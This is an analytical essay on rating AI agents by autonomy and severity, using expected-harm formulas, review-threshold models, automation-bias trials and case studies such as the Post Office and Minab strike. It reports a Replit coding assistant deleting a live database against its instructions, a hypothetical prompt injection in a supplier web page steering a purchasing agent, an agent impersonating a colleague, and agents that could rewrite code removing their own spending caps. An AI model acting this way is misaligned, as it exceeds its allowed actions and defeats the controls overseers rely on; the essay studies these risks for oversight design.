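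Aviation regulators first fix a level of severity and then limit how often errors that severe may occur. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Someone assessing an AI agent could similarly estimate how often it might lose more than €100,000, which is more useful than estimating its average loss. Nobody could establish a rate as low as aviation's from a few hundred test runs, so for very grave harms the assessor would need other evidence, such as a hard limit on what the agent can do.

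### Small harms that add up

The opposite problem arises when each harm is too small to matter by itself. Suppose the unsupervised sorter handles 3,000 invoices a month and misfiles 5% of them, and each error costs €20. The errors cost €3,000 a month, which adds up to more than one fraudulent payment of €200,000 in less than six years.

An assessor can account for repeated errors by multiplying their frequency by their severity, if someone counts them. Several of the measures make this harder. Rabanser and colleagues' weights use only the worst violation in each task, so ten misfiled invoices in one batch count the same as one. AURA-Eval defines scale as the number of entities a single action affects, so an agent that makes the same mistake with 10,000 customers, one at a time, would get a low scale rating for each action.

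The combined harm from many uses of a system can be greater than the sum of the harms from each use alone. An applicant unfairly rejected by one employer's screening program loses one opportunity, but if most employers use the same program, the applicant may not find work at all. Each company could correctly assess the program as a modest risk without anyone assessing the combined effect.

Incident data can also miss diffuse harms, such as job losses, that build up across many events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes this limit in its own tracker, which rates incidents individually. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events", so a single report could cover an accumulated harm. But someone would first have to notice the pattern, which is unlikely if each victim sees only one small error.

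### Agents whose possible actions nobody can list

Engineers often estimate severity by listing the ways a machine can fail. For example, US nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures in a reactor. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the set of possible behaviours is far larger for an agent built on a language model, because it includes every combination of inputs, tool calls and environment states.

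Assessors use an agent's tools and permissions as a stand-in for severity. Several of IMDA's severity factors describe this kind of access, including whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems. An assessor can read the list of tools without predicting what the agent will do. Permissions can also set an upper limit on direct damage, regardless of how the agent behaves. If the bank account behind a payments agent never holds more than €10,000 and has no overdraft, the agent can't lose more than that in one transfer.

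A limit on the damage a system can do has to be technical. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. The assistant's permissions allowed the deletion, so an assessor who relied on the instructions would have underestimated the possible damage.

Permissions can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. An agent can use the same email tool to send a wrong meeting time or a file of passwords, so a rating based on the tool has to reflect the more harmful use. Almost every office agent can send email, and if they all get the same high rating, it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to supervise. Ratings would distinguish between agents better if they included what data each agent can read and whom it can write to.

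Rating an agent too low is the more worrying mistake. Two modest permissions can be dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak the files, though neither permission alone would let it. Permission to run code is especially hard to assess, because the agent can write itself new tools. This may partly explain why Cihon and colleagues' raters agreed so poorly about what agents could do.

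Other dangers don't appear in the agent's permissions, as with the payment adviser or a sorter whose folder feeds an automatic payment run. To estimate severity in these cases, an assessor has to find out who or what acts on the agent's output.

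## How autonomy and severity combine into expected harm

Expected harm is the average loss a system would cause if the same situation came up many times. To estimate it, one can multiply the number of actions the system takes by the probability that an action is wrong. Some errors do no damage because a person or a program stops them in time. The share they stop is the catch rate, so 1 minus the catch rate is the share that gets through. Multiplying by the average severity of those errors gives the expected harm:

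**Expected harm = number of actions × error probability × (1 − catch rate) × severity**

Suppose the payments agent misfiles 5% of 3,000 invoices a month, as before. It also handles 50 large payments a month and gets one in 1,000 of them wrong, with each error costing €200,000.

| Setting | Actions a month | Error probability | Catch rate | Severity | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
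| Unsupervised sorter | 3,000 | 5% | 0% | €20 | €3,000 |
| Payment adviser, careful clerk | 50 | 0.1% | 80% | €200,000 | €2,000 |
| Payment adviser, inattentive clerk | 50 | 0.1% | 20% | €200,000 | €8,000 |
| Unsupervised payer | 50 | 0.1% | 0% | €200,000 | €10,000 |

Each of the sorter's errors is trivial, but it does slightly more expected harm than the payment adviser does with a careful clerk. If the clerk is inattentive, the payment adviser is nearly as harmful as the unsupervised payer.

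Nagaraj and Lee (2026) divide up the factors differently in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapting the formula banks use for loan losses. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius" (how much the action can reach). Their severity factor already accounts for the chance that someone detects and repairs the harm.

### Which factors autonomy changes

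An agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more in a day, so total harm can rise even as its error rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives an example from US crash reports. Incidents involving automated driving systems fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, but the distance driven grew about 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents rose from 537 to 1,021. Most involved property damage rather than injury, and the totals don't subtract the crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles.

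Autonomy also changes the catch rate. When an approval step is removed, only later checks can catch errors, and a growing workload can weaken the approval steps that remain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company where AI came to write about 90% of code changes. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approvals without comments roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed stable, perhaps because the company had also introduced automated review. Less thorough human review therefore doesn't always let more errors through.

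Some changes get no human review. In the data behind *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people other than the author reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no trace of AI. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the share was below 30%. Even if those reviewers caught 80% of the errors in the changes they read, they would catch less than 24% of errors overall. Agents explain only part of this gap, since the same developers' review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024.

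Requiring approval for everything can even reduce the catch rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that people who must approve many actions become complacent and catch fewer errors than they would by auditing a sample. For example, a reviewer who skims every action and notices 10% of the errors catches fewer than one who checks a random quarter of the actions and notices 80% of the errors in that quarter, or 20% of all errors. A company can measure its own catch rate by adding known errors to the approval queue, as Reid and colleagues recommend, provided reviewers have their normal workload during the test.

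The effect on error probability is less predictable. Shang and colleagues found tentative evidence that agents may act less safely without oversight. But a person who intervenes in work they don't understand can introduce new errors, and in that case removing them would make the work more accurate.

### How unnoticed errors grow

Autonomy can make an error more severe, because some errors become more expensive the longer they go unnoticed and the agent builds on them. Other errors are equally severe at any level of autonomy. For example, a misfiled invoice costs €20 to move whether or not a bookkeeper approved it.

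*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing hidden instructions to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent places 40 orders at about 20% above the market price before the monthly review. An assessor could count these as 40 errors, and say that autonomy increased their number, or as one error whose severity grew fortyfold. Either method works, but using both would count the same harm twice.

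The chance that something goes wrong before anyone checks also grows with the number of steps. If each step has probability *h* of being harmful, Nagaraj and Lee give the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With a 0.4% chance per step, this is about 4.7% after 12 steps and 9.2% after 24. The growth is slightly slower than proportional under this formula, although Nagaraj and Lee describe it as faster.

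Agents often fail to notice their own errors. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically came 18% of the way through the run, long before its effects were visible. In 72% of runs, the agents had already received evidence of the mistake, and in 88% of those runs none of them acted on it. In a separate example, an agent couldn't find a colleague called Alex Turner in the company chat, so it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to the wrong person and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

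Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures don't measure how often agents correct themselves. Undoing an error late does seem difficult, because returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs.

An AI agent can also limit the spread of errors by checking other agents' work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that agents working in parallel without checking each other amplified errors in their working records by a factor of 17.2. A central coordinating agent reduced this factor to 4.4. The effect on whole tasks was much smaller, a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, so most of the extra errors apparently didn't change whether the task succeeded.

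### When reviewing an action pays

Without review, the expected loss from an action is its error probability times its severity. Review removes the share of that loss given by the catch rate. It therefore pays when error probability × catch rate × severity is greater than the cost of the review, or equivalently when

**severity > cost of review ÷ (error probability × catch rate)**

Suppose a shop's agent issues refunds, 1% of them are wrong, and a wrong refund loses the full amount. A review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. Review is then worth its cost only for refunds above $5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = $625, which includes a $1,000 refund but not a $100 one. If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to $2,500, and the $1,000 refund is no longer worth reviewing. That refund is as risky as before, but the review prevents less of the loss, so the shop might do better to improve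 the review than to abandon it.

Human review adds delay as well as wage costs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends more autonomy when a decision is needed faster than a competent person could make it, or when waiting would help an attacker.

In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive nearly the same threshold for software that decides how closely to check each action an agent proposes. They simulated agents taking 20 actions per run and compared ways of choosing which actions to check, giving each method the same computing budget. They measured harm on an artificial scale, where unchecked agents score 0.428.

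| Check first the actions with the highest | Average harm per run | Runs with a serious error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 0.184 | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Severity | 0.136 | 4.38% | 13.8% |
| Error probability × severity | 0.120 | 5.82% | 12.6% |

Using both factors led to the least total harm, as the formula would predict. Severity alone came fairly close and was best at preventing serious errors, but it sent twice as many actions to a person as error probability did. These results depend on assumptions about how well each check works, such as that human approval stops 96% of errors, and a lower figure could change the comparison. The simulation also compares severity with error probability, not with autonomy. Each rule determines how much autonomy the agent has, since the agent takes any unchecked action independently.

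Review can save more than it costs and still leave an unacceptable risk. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss, which is an expected loss of $1,000 per action. A $5 review that catches 80% of errors reduces the expected loss to $200. But if a company takes 10,000 such actions, then even with review it has an expected loss of $2 million and about an 18% chance of losing $10 million at least once. If that risk is unacceptable, the company would need to reduce the possible loss in some other way, such as by capping what the agent can spend or removing its permission to act.

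Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action. This is reasonable for monitoring after the event, but not for a clerk who approves payments beforehand. Their simulation is more persuasive because it doesn't make that assumption. Its reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine but can't examine everything. About 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still end in an irreversible loss, or about 660 losses a year at a million sessions a year. The parameters are invented, but any imperfect check will let many errors through if the volume is high enough.

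### A model for choosing the level of autonomy

The review threshold applies to one action at a time. Darapaneni and colleagues instead ask what share of an agent's actions should go ahead without review. They call this share *a* and write the average cost per action as

**T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)**

Here *c* is the cost of reviewing an action and *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one. The last term, β, represents how much unreviewed errors build on each other. Reviewing less saves money, but each further unreviewed action does more harm than the one before. The cost is lowest at

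**a\* = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)**

as long as this is between 0 and 1. With a review cost of $5 and β at 1.5, an agent that does $4 of expected harm per unreviewed action should take only about 8% of its actions without review. If the harm is $5 or more, someone should review everything.

Darapaneni and colleagues also write that full autonomy doesn't pay when errors build on each other, but by their own equation it is cheapest whenever *h* is at most *c* ÷ (1 + 2β), which is $1.25 in this example. They also give a best level of 0.78 for an agent whose harm is a third of the review cost, but the equation gives 0.67.

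A bigger problem is that the model treats reviewed actions as harmless. If reviewers catch only a share *k* of the harm, the simplest correction changes the best share of unreviewed actions to (*c* − *kh*) ÷ (2β*h*). In the $4 example, that share rises from 8% with perfect review to 15% when reviewers catch 80% of the harm, and to 35% when they catch 20%. Poor review makes more autonomy optimal only because reviewing an action prevents less harm. The total cost per action, including harm, rises from about $5 with perfect review to about $7.50 when reviewers catch 20% of the harm.

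In its tests of rules for sending cases to people, *READY or Not* (2026) also found that the assumed success rate of human review, rather than the agent's capability, determined how much reliability was achievable.

Nobody has estimated the balancing model's parameters for a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, so a company can't yet use it to choose an autonomy level. The model does clarify how the two dimensions relate, with severity as an input, through *h*, and autonomy as the decision. Since an agent's actions can differ greatly in severity, Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a separate autonomy level for each class of action rather than one for the whole agent.

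### The argument against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy. It ranks agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest of five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The next three levels successively let the model choose between paths, decide how to use tools and decide whether the program continues. At the highest level, a "fully autonomous" agent writes and runs new code.

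"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" groups claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles under 14 values. It judges that risks grow with autonomy for nine of them, including safety, privacy and security, and expects autonomy to bring both risks and benefits for the other five, such as efficiency. The paper finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so it concludes that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. It argues that agents under some human control offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

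The claim that risk rises with autonomy fits the formula, at least when everything else stays the same, but the size of the increase depends on severity. Removing a reviewer who catches 80% of errors makes expected harm five times as large whatever an error costs. If an error costs €20, expected harm rises by €16 per error, and if it costs €200,000, expected harm rises by €160,000.

Mitchell and colleagues also didn't measure how much harm agents do at each level. They close with the example of a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems. This is a good argument for human checks when the stakes are enormous. But the computers only advised people, so the example illustrates the danger of high severity at least as well as that of high autonomy.

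The paper's definition of full autonomy makes the comparison harder. An agent that writes code inside a sealed test environment would rank at the top level, while one that makes €200,000 payments with existing tools would rank lower. Elsewhere the paper specifies code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude the sealed agent. But full autonomy would then depend partly on what the agent can affect, so the definition would already include some of the severity.

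A company might rate an agent's severity as low because its banking software caps payments at €10,000. If the agent can write code that removes the cap, that rating no longer holds. High autonomy then makes it impossible to put a reliable limit on severity. This is a good reason to avoid giving an agent both high autonomy and the ability to remove its limits, even without data on past harm.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts these concerns but argues that agents can work within a delegated scope, with authenticated credentials and duties to the people they represent. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that can escape their limits, so this proposal is compatible with much of what they want. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the limits will work in practice.

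### Separable does not mean independent

Autonomy and severity are separable if someone can assess each without knowing the other and change one while holding the other fixed. The payments agent meets this test, because removing the clerk changes its autonomy but not the cost of a fraudulent payment. Statistical independence is the much stronger claim that, across real systems, a system's autonomy gives no information about how much damage it could do. Height and weight, for example, are separable but not independent. Tall people tend to be heavier, but a doctor still needs a patient's weight to calculate a dose that depends on it.

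Autonomy and severity could be correlated in either direction. Companies may give their most autonomous agents broad permissions so that they can finish long tasks, which would let those agents do more severe harm. But companies may also require approval for the most dangerous actions, which would reduce autonomy where severity is high.

Incident data don't yet show which effect is larger. In the main dataset of *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), about 8% of the records on assistants involved actual harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records were flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated before they caused harm. A separate calculation on the full catalogue, adjusted for how each case came to light, found no clear trend. The shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that needed approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully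 autonomous ones. Some of the groups contained only one or two records, and the registry measured whether harm occurred, not how severe it was.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compares low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents in a collection of 695, but it draws no conclusions from the number of each because the counts reflect what people chose to report. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) predicts that more automation leads to more harm and leaves testing this to future work. The test would need more than 500 incidents with measured losses and the number of deployments they came from, since a failure rate can't be calculated from a count of failures alone.

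Multiplying the average of each factor in the formula can give the wrong expected harm if the factors are correlated. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack hits 3% of sessions and makes harmful actions more likely, recovery less likely and the blast radius larger. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775, or 2.1 times as much.

Using averages can also overstate expected harm. Suppose 1% of an agent's payments are wrong. It makes 90 payments of €1,000 without review and 10 of €100,000 with a reviewer who catches 90% of errors. The expected loss is €900 from the small payments and €1,000 from the large ones, a total of €1,900. Using the average payment and the average catch rate gives about €9,900, because the averages don't reflect that the reviewer checks only the large payments. It is safer to calculate the expected harm for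 each type of action and then add the results.

Even a strong correlation between autonomy and severity wouldn't justify dropping one of them. A rule based on autonomy alone would still miss exceptions, such as an adviser whose mistakes cost €200,000. It could also destroy the correlation it relied on. If autonomous agents do little damage because companies restrict the dangerous ones, a regulator might decide to stop checking severity. Companies would then have less reason to keep the restrictions, and the next autonomous agents could be much more dangerous.

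## Severe harm from systems that only advise or assist

Some of the worst harm linked to computer systems has involved systems that made no final decisions. People who make the final decision reduce harm by catching the system's errors, but they catch few if they accept its advice unchecked or have too little time to check it. If millions of people consult the system, many errors get through even when most users are careful. Users offer no protection if they intend harm, and perhaps very little if they are the ones at risk.

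### How often people accept wrong advice

Much of the early research on over-reliance concerned settings such as cockpits and control rooms. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared higher and lower degrees of automation. People with more automation did better while it worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match) and worse when it broke down and they had to take over (−0.34). The trade-off was steepest when the automation selected an action as well as analysing information. The payment adviser also selects an action, because it recommends whether to pay.

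Most of the participants were students, and only nine of the experiments measured what happened after a breakdown. This adds to Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about applying such research to complex workplaces. But Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a similar effect in simulated air traffic control. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, people resolved it faster if they had been using the less automated version.

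Wrong advice is often harder to notice than a breakdown because it can look exactly like right advice. Newer trials therefore study how people respond to errors in the advice itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

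Doctors given flawed AI suggestions scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given error-free ones scored 85%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed suggestions, it averaged about 28 points in each. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Experience seems to help only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

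| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The way a system presents its advice can also affect how often people repeat its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some of them with unedited advice from the language model GPT-4. When the model offered a single diagnosis with little or no explanation and was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong answer 25–31% of the time. When it offered a ranked list of five diagnoses and the top one was wrong, they gave that answer 63–80% of the time. Some of them might have made the same mistakes without the model's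 advice.

A third version of the advice explained the model's reasoning step by step. Radiologists who received it still repeated about 30% of the model's wrong diagnoses, but their overall accuracy was 12 points higher than that of colleagues without AI, so advice that causes some errors can still be worth having.

People outside their field of expertise may catch even fewer errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let some of them consult a chatbot secretly set up to answer certain questions wrongly. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong, than it was without a chatbot. Across all three, participants accepted faulty answers 73% of the time and overruled them 20% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads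 AI users to abandon logical thinking*. The inattentive clerk in the payments example catches errors at the same 20% rate.

People are less likely to check an AI's output when checking takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction required extra effort, and participants who liked AI also corrected fewer.

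### Does the same thing happen in real work?

Experiments may exaggerate automation bias, because participants often have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Some studies of experts doing their real tasks did find automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker than in other studies.

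A trial in Kenyan clinics suggests that professionals can also rely on AI too little. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care. For about half of the officers, a language model reviewed their notes and offered advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the other patients, which was not a significant difference.

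Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most urgent alerts. They considered only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, but the officers fully followed the advice in just 195 cases. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Since they found most of the advice sound, officers probably ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

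Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. These results are reassuring about ordinary care but less so about rare disasters. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

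### The Dutch benefits scandal and the Post Office

An organisation can make it almost impossible for its staff to question a computer's output. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a civil servant reviewed the applications with high scores but received no explanation of the scores. Amnesty also found that the program treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Such a process can fall outside legal protections that apply only to "solely automated" decisions, because a person is involved.

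Officials, not the program, decided to stop benefits and demand repayment. They wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Many lost their homes or jobs, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The program was only one cause. Many of the cases came from investigations of childcare agencies, and the debts were large because officials read the law as requiring parents to repay everything after a minor mistake.

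In the British Post Office scandal, an accounting system called Horizon, which was built by Fujitsu and did not use AI, showed branch account shortfalls that often didn't exist. Post Office managers treated the figures as evidence of theft or false accounting and demanded that the people who ran the branches pay the money back. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on Horizon data. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

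Horizon couldn't accuse, prosecute or convict anyone, so it had no autonomy in those decisions. The people who made them had strong reasons to doubt the system, including similar complaints from hundreds of branch managers. But the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Defendants rarely had access to the records that could have provided it.

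### Consulting one system millions of times

Both of these systems influenced thousands of decisions, which is partly why they did so much harm. A fault in a central accounting system can affect every branch that uses it, not just the clients of one bad accountant.

Chatbots operate on a far larger scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. If one in 1,000 of them received a harmful reply, that would be 1,200 people a week.

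The same arithmetic applies to good advice. A chatbot that helps most of those 1.2 million people could prevent many more deaths than it contributes to. Whether it does depends on how people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a study in which 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Those who consulted a chatbot chose no better than those who used other methods. A company that tests only the chatbot's answers could therefore overestimate how much it helps the public.

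### Too little time to check

Checking advice takes time, and people who are short of time rely more on the machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with AI advice and a time limit on half of the images. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent, which in the formula for expected harm means higher severity with an unchanged catch rate.

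When people get time to consider a case also seems to matter. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews and emergency dispatchers, cites research in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a case before seeing the AI's suggestion. They were less likely to follow the suggestion blindly if they had enough time after seeing it.

A car with level 2 automation does more than advise, but it still relies on an attentive driver, who may have only seconds to react. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact. That is enough time for a driver who is watching the road to react,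 but one who first has to look up and work out what is happening may need longer.

Research on drivers' attention is less clear than those crashes might suggest. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on.

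Soldiers may also have to judge advice in seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from images shown for seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, they switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for civilians of similar age and education.

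The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment couldn't establish that. It also didn't involve fatigue, danger or a superior officer waiting for an answer. Both groups often ignored correct advice, which Kahn and colleagues recorded in about 45% of trials.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children.

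The US military was using the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps identify targets. People decide which targets to strike. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Before the war, a staff of 20 in one army unit had used it to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people.

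How much AI contributed to the strike is disputed. Erfan's account relies on a Bloomberg investigation, in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. AI gets more of the blame in the headline than in these findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

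Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

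Palantir's statement and the officials' account could both be true. If the military's records wrongly listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed them as designed and still recommended the school as a target. The remaining protection would have been a person who compared the record with recent images. A process that takes minutes and involves fewer staff leaves less opportunity for that check.

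There is little evidence that AI targeting has generally made strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction. Maven may not have caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons.

### Users who are at risk or mean harm

In the cases so far, the person who received the advice could have stopped a mistake from harming someone else. A person who is suicidal or delusional may be unable to judge a chatbot's reply, and perhaps nobody else will see it.

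Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy.

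The number of people harmed is not established, and causation will be hard to prove because some users would have come to harm without a chatbot. But in the alleged cases, the chatbot only produced text, and users decided what to do.

In the most extreme case, a system that only answers questions could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The person in control would then be the source of the danger, so requiring their approval for each step would not prevent the harm. Any protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's refusals, the provider's monitoring, or the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the practical work.

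Experts disagree about how much difference AI advice makes to such a person, since a lot of information is already public and laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Those with AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks than those with only the internet. This result is only weakly reassuring now, because models have improved a lot since mid-2025. Anthropic had already added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give people meaningful help with such weapons.

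Even a small increase in probability can matter at this level of severity. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, advice that raises its probability by one in 10,000 adds ten expected deaths, however little autonomy the system has.

### Are these harms the human's fault?

One objection is that a person made the decision in each of these cases, so the harm reflects human failure and the system needs no closer oversight. Kahn and colleagues partly agree. They argue that automation bias is better described as human error than as a software fault, unless an organisation's procedures tell people to follow the output without thinking. They also suggest training can reduce it.

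A person can be to blame for trusting a machine, but the machine's maker can share that blame. In August 2025, a Miami jury found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a crash that killed a 22-year-old woman. The car was on Autopilot, and the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In the Post Office scandal, managers wrongly blamed branch operators for errors in the software.

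Deciding how closely to oversee a system requires a forecast of how much harm will occur, including harm from the mistakes people are likely to make. This is a separate task from deciding whom to punish. If a hospital expects its doctors to accept a quarter of an AI adviser's wrong diagnoses, it should plan for that rate whether or not the doctors would be negligent.

The design of the system can also change how often people err. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to different versions of the advice, and those who saw a ranked list repeated wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as those who saw a single suggestion. The radiologists themselves probably don't account for all of that difference. Training has limits too, since the doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice even after 20 hours of training.

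Severe harm can also occur when people trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

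## Highly autonomous systems that do little damage, and when that changes

An agent that checks a company's servers for outages every few minutes works without supervision and can do almost no harm. Much of what agents do independently seems to be about as mundane. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which examined the approval habits of Claude Code users and rated the actions of many other agents for autonomy and risk.

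### A million agent actions

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface that lets other companies build software on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. This makes the score closer to severity than to risk as engineers usually define it. A low autonomy score means the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appeared to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

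| Cluster | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
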